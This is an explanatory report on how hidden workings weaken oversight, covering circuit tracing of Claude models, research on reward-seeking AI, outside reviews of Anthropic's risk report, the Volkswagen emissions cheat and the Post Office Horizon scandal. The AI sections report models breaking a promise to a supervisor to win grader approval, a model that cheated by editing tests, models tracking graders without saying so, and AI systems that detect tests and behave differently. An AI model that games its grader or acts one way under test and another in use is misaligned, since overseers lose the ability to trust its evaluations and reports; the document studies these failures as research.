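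Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore analyze networks using other units that are easier to interpret.

1. They train a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce the output of the neurons. The training penalises having many features active at once, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token.
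2. They let a feature in one layer contribute directly to all later layers. Otherwise, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, the same concept would tend to turn up again as a separate feature in each layer.
3. They substitute the features for the neurons and run the model on one prompt. Because the substitute is imperfect, they add correction terms that make its output match the original exactly. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between tokens.
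4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. The result is a network of causes called an attribution graph.
5. They remove the features that matter least. This typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses 20% of the behaviour it explains. They then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
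6. They return to the original model and suppress or activate some of the features, to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and one through features for Texas.

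The researchers then tested the second route. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

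The same method showed that the model sometimes plans ahead. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, which ended in that word. A reader could not tell from the finished poem alone whether the model had planned the rhyme or improvised it.

### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they thought even these graphs showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

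The substitute model is a weak point. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an uncorrected substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in only half the cases. The test prompts were harder than average, because the researchers left out those where the original was very confident. Corrections make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The substitute may also reach the same answer through different steps, so the Sacramento experiment is better evidence than the graph. And because the method copies the attention pattern, it does not explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

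Each graph also covers only one prompt. Even after removing the least important features, researchers may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections to examine. The Dallas graph shows that people can work out what some internal steps mean, but not what the model would do with a question about Lyon. It also does not rule out unwanted behaviour on every prompt, as a proof could. Anthropic later released tools for making such graphs of models with public weights, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so outside researchers can check the method.

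### Training as an incentive

Developers mostly steer models without knowing what happens inside them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, an automatic grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This rewards the model for its output, regardless of the internal process that produced it.

Suppose one model does what its user wants, while another does whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader gives high scores to what users want, the two models produce the same outputs, so training doesn't favor the first. As with the turnstile, different mechanisms can produce the same results. The models behave differently only when the grader makes a mistake or is absent, and in those cases the scores give no useful guidance.

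Real models have learned the wrong thing in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that received a reward for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right, where the coin happened to be. Another program seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

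Højmark and colleagues studied what they call reward-seeking models, which aim for the grader's approval. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and some write about what the grader probably wants. But a model can act on information about its grader without mentioning it, and what it writes does not always match what it then does. The researchers therefore looked for a test that would make reward-seeking models behave differently from other models.

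### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The researchers further train two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the copies behave differently in the same situation, the difference shows whose preferences influence the model more. A "belief" here is information from the documents that affects what the model does.

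Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may not believe it, or may recognise the test and adjust its response. The documents also have to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences, because in early trials with only one, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing as that authority.

The researchers applied the test to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete its coding assignment only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

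| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before it read any documents, the late model already broke its promise at close to the higher rate. It mostly kept its promise when the documents said that the grader valued honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. A test that measured only how often the model kept its promises could have made it look honest.

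In further tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less during training when the researchers set these other authorities against each other, so a general increase in suggestibility does not explain the change.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. The method usually identified the right authority. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style,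 that version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The results on o3 are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They do not show how the released version of o3 behaves, because that version had safety training. Training on the documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, since the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. The method may stop working if future models can recognise that someone has planted the information.

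### Looking for the grader inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of reward-seeking in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report a result that Anthropic published in 2026, from a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

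The second finding concerns Claude Fable 5. Anthropic used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating one piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish training tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, and the distinction became clearer as training went on. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which is evidence that it had been using that information.

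This is one of the strongest interpretability results of 2026 because it reveals something about a leading model that its outputs alone would not. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a probe for graders does not find other unwanted aims, just as a log contains only what its programmer thought to record.

### What an outside review can establish

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed whether its own models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend. It argued that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also listed reasons why it might be wrong. Models may recognise tests more often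 than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular situations that testers have not tried.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

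The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence but could not check the underlying data or run their own tests. They also compared the internal version with the public one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change, although they made minor edits in response to its comments.

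METR had much more access for a second review, of the risk that AI models might speed up AI research dangerously. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Because the two reviews covered different questions, comparing them does not show how much difference the extra access made.

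More access helps a reviewer only if there is a reliable way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but she notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A reviewer with all of Anthropic's test results would still have this problem, because a reward-seeking model could have produced the same results as one that does what its developers want.

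## How hidden behaviour weakens rewards and penalties

Buyers and regulators seldom operate or redesign a computer system themselves. They steer it through the people responsible for it, rewarding good work and penalising bad. This works only if they can tell good work from bad. If they cannot, they may reward whatever looks good, as a training process can when it scores only a model's output.

### Hidden action and the arithmetic of deterrence

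Economists call it hidden action when one party pays or regulates another but sees only part of what the other does. An insurer cannot see how carefully a customer drives, and a software buyer cannot see how carefully a programmer checks her code. In the related problem of hidden information, the seller already knows something about the product that the buyer does not. According to TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), the security researcher Tyler Moore classified many computer security failures under these two headings.

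Suppose a company can gain G by breaking a rule. If p is the chance that the regulator catches it and F is the fine, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when

p × F > G

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, the economist George Stigler (1974) called the probability of punishment times the fine (p × F) the expected punishment. Suppose a company would gain $1 million by breaking a rule, and the fine is $10 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected punishment is $2 million, and the company does better to obey. At 5%, the expected punishment is only $500,000, so the company does better to cheat. At 10%, the expected punishment equals the gain.

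The regulator could restore deterrence at 5% by raising the fine above 20 million. A larger fine costs little more to collect, but a company that owns 8 million cannot pay 20 million. Stigler pointed out that if a minor offence carries the same punishment as a grave one, nothing discourages an offender from committing the grave one. Courts also convict some innocent people, and higher fines make those mistakes more harmful.

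Stigler built on a model by Gary Becker, another economist, in which the offender weighs two possible results:

expected utility = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the money the offence brings in, and U measures how much a given sum is worth to the offender. For someone who dislikes risk, doubling the fine should deter at least as well as doubling the chance of conviction. But *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) acknowledges that people with experience of the courts generally believe the chance matters more. If they are right, hidden behaviour weakens penalties more than the simple condition suggests, because it lowers the chance of conviction, which offenders respond to most.

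### How software lowers the chance of detection

Hidden workings directly lower p, the chance of detection. Any mechanic who opens an engine may notice a part that doesn't belong, but few people outside the company that wrote the engine's software can read it. Detection therefore depends mostly on outside tests and on whether an insider talks.

Discreteness makes those tests less informative because a program can have one mode for the test and another for use. Moore's black-box experiments showed that no finite series of tests can rule this out. By contrast, if a continuous mechanism has a known limit on how fast its output can change and runs cleanly on a test bench, it cannot run many times dirtier in use at almost the same speed and load.

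Suppose one maker in ten cheats, and honest makers pass an official test 95% of the time. If the cheating makers use a crude mechanical method and pass only 20% of the time, they account for 2.3% of the products that pass, so a pass removes most of the regulator's doubt. If they cheat with software and always pass, they account for 10.5%. A pass then leaves the regulator slightly more suspicious than before the test, because a few honest makers fail and no cheating makers do.

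Testing more copies does not help either, because cars with the same program will all pass the same test. Stigler noted that an offender who runs a risk p of conviction for each offence has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n of at least one conviction in n offences. At 5% per offence, this chance passes one half at 14 offences. The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which they are not for 14 cars with the same program. But someone who finds the cheat in one car has found it in all of them, and the maker may have to answer for every car it sold.

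### Good software that cannot prove it is good

Buyers can reward good products and penalise bad ones only if they can tell them apart. George Akerlof showed that when they cannot, bad products can drive good ones out of the market. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied this argument to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which, but buyers don't. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and the good cars stay unsold. The same can happen with carefully made software, because checking it thoroughly costs money and a buyer who cannot see the difference will not pay extra.

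An independent evaluation could show buyers the difference, but Anderson warned that much depends on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products that it planned to use. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the seller pays a commercial laboratory, and so has reason to shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. In theory, a lax laboratory could lose its licence. Anderson had been involved in about six disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory, although disputed evaluations are probably worse than average.

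Akerlof's argument assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for security, which it calls a market for "silver bullets", where sellers are as ignorant as buyers. The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Those companies were using the controls, so the survey is better evidence about buyers than about sellers. Still, programmers often lose track of what they have built, and a seller's ignorance changes the remedy. A seller who knows about a defect can be penalised for hiding it, but if nobody knows about it, someone first has to pay to find it.

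Formal verification lets good sellers prove their claims to buyers, at least for properties that someone can specify. A buyer with a proof checker can check the proof instead of trusting the seller. As proofs become easier to produce, a careful seller's rivals will find it harder to explain why they have none.

### Rewarding what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week, and her employer can count the features she completes but cannot see how secure they are. For simplicity, we can assume that the value of her work is the hours she spends on features multiplied by the hours on security.

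| Hours on features | Hours on security | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

If she has no preference between the tasks, even a small bonus for features makes the last row the best choice for her and the worst for her employer. On a flat salary, she has no reason to neglect security. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the more easily a worker can shift effort between tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be, and that sometimes the best contract has no bonus at all.

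Enforcement agencies can have the same trouble with their own work. Stigler described how the US Federal Trade Commission accounted for its policing of fur and textile labels in 1966 by reporting that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases. He considered such figures a poor way to decide how much enforcement was needed. They measure how much work the inspectors did, but not how many labels were truthful.

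An emissions limit that a regulator enforces only in a laboratory gives carmakers a strong reason to make cars run cleanly in the laboratory and a much weaker reason to make them run cleanly on the road.

### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a pollutant, were about to take effect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people involved realised they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough Americans would buy. They decided to cheat with software that ran the full emission controls during official tests and cut them back in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed.

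Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and advertised them as "clean diesel". Manufacturers certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their own cars comply, so the law relied heavily on manufacturers' honesty. Buyers could not measure NOx themselves and had little reason to try, because most of the harm fell on other people.

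The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal driving. They fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and over hills in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). A state laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official test.

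| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | no laboratory comparison | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on rural hills |

The report did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Innocent explanations were hard to find. The engineers found no fault codes in any of the three cars, and they measured road emissions with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Car C showed that a diesel could stay within the limit on most routes. Thompson and colleagues cautioned against drawing conclusions about diesels in general from three cars.

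None of this required access to the code or much money. The project's award was $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). But the measurements showed only that something was wrong, and for more than 18 months Volkswagen employees gave regulators test results and presentations that pointed to harmless technical problems. They also told regulators and customers that a software update would improve emissions, when its purpose was to refine the cheating. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015. Two months later it also accused Volkswagen over some larger engines from model years 2014 to 2016, and Volkswagen then admitted that the software had been in all its larger American diesels since 2009, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

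In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. Its main American penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion:

| What the payment covered | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2.0-litre cars and the associated environmental harm | $14.7 billion |
| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion |
| Civil claims over the environment, customs and finance | $1.5 billion |
| 3.0-litre cars and the associated environmental harm | $1 billion |

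That is roughly $34,000 for each car. Worldwide, the software was in 11 million vehicles, and the company had paid more than €32 billion by July 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. DW reported that a German court sentenced a former head of diesel engine development to four and a half years in prison and another former employee to two years and seven months, and gave two others suspended sentences.

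The deterrence condition helps explain why penalties this large did not prevent the scheme. If managers had expected to gain $2 billion by cheating and had known the penalty would be $20 billion, it would have deterred them only if they thought the chance of detection was above 10%. They had reason to think it was lower, because the cars passed every official test for years. The penalty also fell mainly on the company, and the people who made the decision could hope to have moved on by then.

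### Testing cars where people drive them

Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software in its regular checks. The 2017 settlement also required the company to road-test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. In Europe, a working group was already preparing in 2014 to add road tests to the approval of new cars. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using the American results and data from members of that group.

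Testing cars on the road brings what a regulator measures closer to what she cares about. A carmaker gains less from giving its cars a separate mode for tests if it cannot predict when or how someone will measure them.

Road results are noisier, however. On a journey of nearly 4,000 km, car B emitted six times the limit on average, but it met the limit while cruising on flat stretches of motorway. A regulator who measured only those stretches would have passed it. Regulators therefore need to test cars over many trips or allow a margin of tolerance, which makers can use up.

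Most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions may also have arisen without a Volkswagen-style cheat. The ICCT reported that diesel cars and vans in 11 large markets averaged 2.3 times the NOx limit in real use, though they had passed in the laboratory. Makers can tune an engine for the official test without writing any code to detect it, much as the programmer in the example works on what her employer counts.

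English law treats these two kinds of behaviour differently. In July 2026 Judge Sara Cockerill ruled on sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, in a case with about 1.6 million claimants. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory. According to the press summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a prohibited "defeat device" has to sense the test, and somebody must have intended it to make the emission controls work better during the test. It was not enough to show that the controls worked less well on the road.

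She rejected most of the allegations but made findings against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën over particular devices. Under a broader definition, she would have found more devices, including some in cars from each of the lead manufacturers. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, said she had declined to follow several decisions of the EU's highest court.

Requiring proof of intention makes a claim less likely to succeed, because an exhaust measurement cannot show what an engineer was trying to do. Investigating a system's inner workings is also expensive. One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers, described a vehicle testing programme, extensive disclosure of documents, ten weeks of evidence and a judgment of 369 pages. But a broader rule could penalise honest engineering, as carmakers say that emissions controls may legitimately work differently under certain conditions. That would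 also weaken deterrence, because a company that expects to be penalised whether or not it cheats has less to gain by staying honest.

### Penalising outcomes instead

The West Virginia engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust emissions. This suggests that when a machine's workings are hidden, regulators and courts can reward or penalize its results and leave the workings to its maker. Under strict liability, for instance, whoever causes harm pays for it, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

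Suppose a fault in a product would cause 50 million of harm, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the fault from 4% to 1%. For a maker that pays for all the harm, the precaution saves 3% of 50 million, or 1.5 million a year on average. If the precaution costs 1 million a year, the maker will take it, even though no regulator knows it exists. The saving shrinks when the maker does not pay for all the harm.

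| Situation | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| The maker pays for all the harm | 1,500,000 |
| Victims can trace the harm to the maker one time in five | 300,000 |
| The maker owns only 8 million | 240,000 |
| Both of these problems occur | 48,000 |

In every row but the top one, a precaution that costs 1 million is no longer worthwhile to the maker, although it is still worthwhile to society.

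Anderson's survey of cash machine fraud gives some evidence that putting the loss on the bank reduces fraud. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole difference. American customers did not have to understand a bank's software to benefit from the rule.

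This approach suits cash machine fraud because the victim notices the missing money and knows which bank to ask. It suits diesel pollution much less well. ICCT attributed an estimated 1,100 deaths in the United States in 2015 to diesel NOx above the legal limits, mostly from heavy vehicles, but no family could show which vehicle was responsible. Buyers can identify the maker but may have lost little. Mercedes has argued in a London court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

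Sometimes the person who could prevent a harm is not the one who suffers it. Anderson observed that a computer owner might be willing to spend $100 to protect her own machine but not $1 to stop criminals using it to attack Amazon. He reported a proposal by the economist Hal Varian to charge the operators of the networks that such attacks come from, because they can put pressure on their users.

Very rare disasters are also hard to prevent by rewarding or penalising outcomes. A life-critical system can fall far short of its reliability target and still run for decades without an accident, and during that time its maker's safety record looks the same as a careful maker's. In other cases the product itself records the outcome, so the evidence is only as trustworthy as the product's software.

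Insurance can help by involving someone with money at stake. Anderson mentions laboratories that insurers run to test equipment for their member companies, where the evaluator's side pays for a bad evaluation. But insurers also face a hidden-action problem, because insured customers have less reason to take care. Software is also harder to insure because one fault in a popular program can affect thousands of customers on the same day. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer can plan for the average.

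### Duties to disclose

Where outcomes are slow or hard to trace, a regulator can require manufacturers to report what they know. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security holes that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and the main notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

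Until then, companies had disclosed such holes mostly voluntarily, according to *Get Ready*, by the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026). The Act's full security requirements for products apply only from December 2027 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The European Commission notes that, in exceptional cases, the national team that receives a report may delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries. Caution is reasonable because attackers can use details of an unrepaired hole.

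The duty to report should work best when a maker knows about an attack and other people might reveal it. Victims and security researchers often discover attacks on their own, so a maker that stays silent risks being caught. The duty works less well for attacks the maker has not noticed, and a company that monitors its products poorly will have less to report. It also would not have exposed a scheme like Volkswagen's, because the maker itself, rather than an outside attacker, was exploiting the software.

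*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines more generally when disclosure is enough. It compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and identifies a different obstacle in each.

| What stops the overseer from seeing | Rost's example | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker keeps understandable information secret | Software that advises judges on sentencing | Yes |
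| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised in the US | Partly |
| Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Nobody has a reliable way to verify the thing that matters | Nuclear-style inspections applied to AI | No |
| The system detects tests and behaves differently | Leading AI models in British government evaluations | No |
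| The company sets, runs and interprets its own tests | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

Rost rated all six cases himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He ordered them by how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers. But the most capable systems in his sample also have some of the weakest institutions, and he concedes that six cases cannot separate the effects of the two. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a partial exception to his last row, though Anthropic kept the right to veto one of them.

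Volkswagen's engine software is an awkward case for this scheme. Rost writes that a low-capability system that detects and games its evaluation would count against his ordering. The software did this, though it is not AI and so falls outside his sample. Disclosure would probably have been enough in this case, because engineers had written the code deliberately and other engineers with access to it could have worked out what it did. Whether disclosure is enough therefore depends on whether anyone can understand what the maker discloses, as well as on whether the system reacts to tests. A trained model may react to tests in a way that nobody can find in its weights, even if the developer discloses all of them.

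Rost points out that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works, and he rates the US Food and Drug Administration highly partly because it can recall medical devices. The regulator still needs enough evidence of harm to justify such an order.

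## Proof and responsibility when software causes harm

A regulator can recall a product without understanding it, but a court deciding who is responsible for harm must find out what happened, why, and who could have prevented it. Software's hidden workings make each of these harder to establish.

Much of the evidence about what happened is in the system's logs, and the party the victim is accusing often holds them.

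Logs also record events but not their causes, so investigators of the Ethiopian Airlines crash had the flight recorder and still disagreed about what caused the false sensor reading.

To decide who could have prevented the harm, a court looks for someone who knew or should have known about the danger and was able to act. A maker that no longer understands its own code can truthfully say it did not know about the danger, and a user can say she had no way to see the fault.

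### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for harm caused by computers. One is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that each person's contribution can look too small to deserve blame.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had replaced the mechanical safety locks of earlier models with software. The programmer had reused code from those models, where the locks had hidden the code's errors. Hospital operators had learned to continue despite error messages, which appeared many times a day without explanation.

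Another barrier is the belief that bugs are a fact of life, so nobody is at fault for them. One Therac-25 routine added 1 to a counter each time it ran. The counter could hold only 256 values, so on every 256th run it returned to zero, and the program then skipped a check on the position of a part in the beam. An operator who pressed a button at that instant could give an overdose. The manufacturer corrected the routine by having it store a fixed number instead of adding 1, so this bug would have taken almost no effort to avoid.

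People also blame the computer itself. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about claiming a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their programs while using licences to disclaim responsibility for them. A fault in a Timberline Software program led an American builder, Mortenson, to bid $1.95 million too little for a contract. In 2000 Washington State's Supreme Court upheld a licence that limited the damages Mortenson could recover to what it had paid for the software.

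### How Horizon produced shortfalls

The British Post Office case involved all four barriers. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the country's local post offices. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock in the branch and compared them with the amounts that Horizon had calculated:

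shortfall = cash Horizon expects − cash in the branch

The Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up any shortfall. A branch could not start the next period until its accounts balanced, so some subpostmasters signed accounts they knew to be wrong. The Post Office then prosecuted many of them for false accounting or theft.

A fault discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how Horizon could report a shortfall when no money was missing. The subpostmistress was recording £8,000 in cash that she had moved to a smaller branch. The screen did not change when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. Its records now showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found that the same fault had occurred 112 times at 88 branches over about five years, though the Post Office or the branches had corrected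 most of the entries.

Led by Alan Bates, 555 claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in its Horizon software had caused false shortfalls. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat. The court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs by the years in which they occurred.

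### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected its output (Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, says it did so partly because the Post Office wanted easier prosecutions (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Bill*).

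Thimbleby notes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up cases and helps courts avoid technical examinations. In principle, it is also easy to challenge. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, describes the threshold for challenging it as low, and once a defendant meets that threshold, the prosecution has to prove that the evidence is reliable.

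A subpostmaster had only the screen and the printouts in her branch, while Fujitsu held the error logs. She needed some evidence of a fault before she could get access to the logs that might prove it. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial in 2010 and did not get them. The court sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant, on her son's tenth birthday.

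Prosecutors could point out that Horizon worked well in thousands of branches. But a system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose it produces 100,000 branch accounts a year, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in one of every 10,000. It then gets 99.99% of the accounts right and creates ten false shortfalls. If ten subpostmasters steal similar amounts that year, the chance that any particular shortfall comes from a fault is

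10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%

The 99.99% figure describes all the accounts, but prosecutors looked only at the accounts with shortfalls. The Post Office never established how often faults caused shortfalls or how often thefts did, and a jury needed both numbers to know what a shortfall proved.

### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

In the autumn of 2010, around the time of Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault affecting about 60 branches. The fault removed a discrepancy from the branch's screen but left it in the central accounts. The staff warned in their note of the meeting that the fault could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures, but Misra's jury did not hear about it.

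The Post Office also denied for years that anyone outside a branch could change the branch's accounts. But Fujitsu staff could insert transactions, and in the original version of Horizon they could make these look like the branch's own. A subpostmaster could therefore be held responsible for an entry that neither she nor her staff had made.

In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had known about bugs in the Horizon software and had not told the courts. The engineer later told the public inquiry that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Post Office stopped most of its Horizon prosecutions after Clarke's advice, but people already convicted did not learn of the advice until 2020.

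Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The Post Office brought most of them itself, so it investigated the cases and decided what to disclose while also claiming the missing money. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. In 2024 the British and Scottish parliaments passed laws to quash most of the rest.

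The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office continued to maintain that Horizon's data was always accurate. Other people could read the logs, so the subpostmasters were kept from the truth mainly by concealment or a refusal to look.

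The dispute over Post Office computers continues. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. The first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal by March 2026, and Lord Beamish complained that the Post Office was opposing the appeal (Hansard).

### Reform of the presumption

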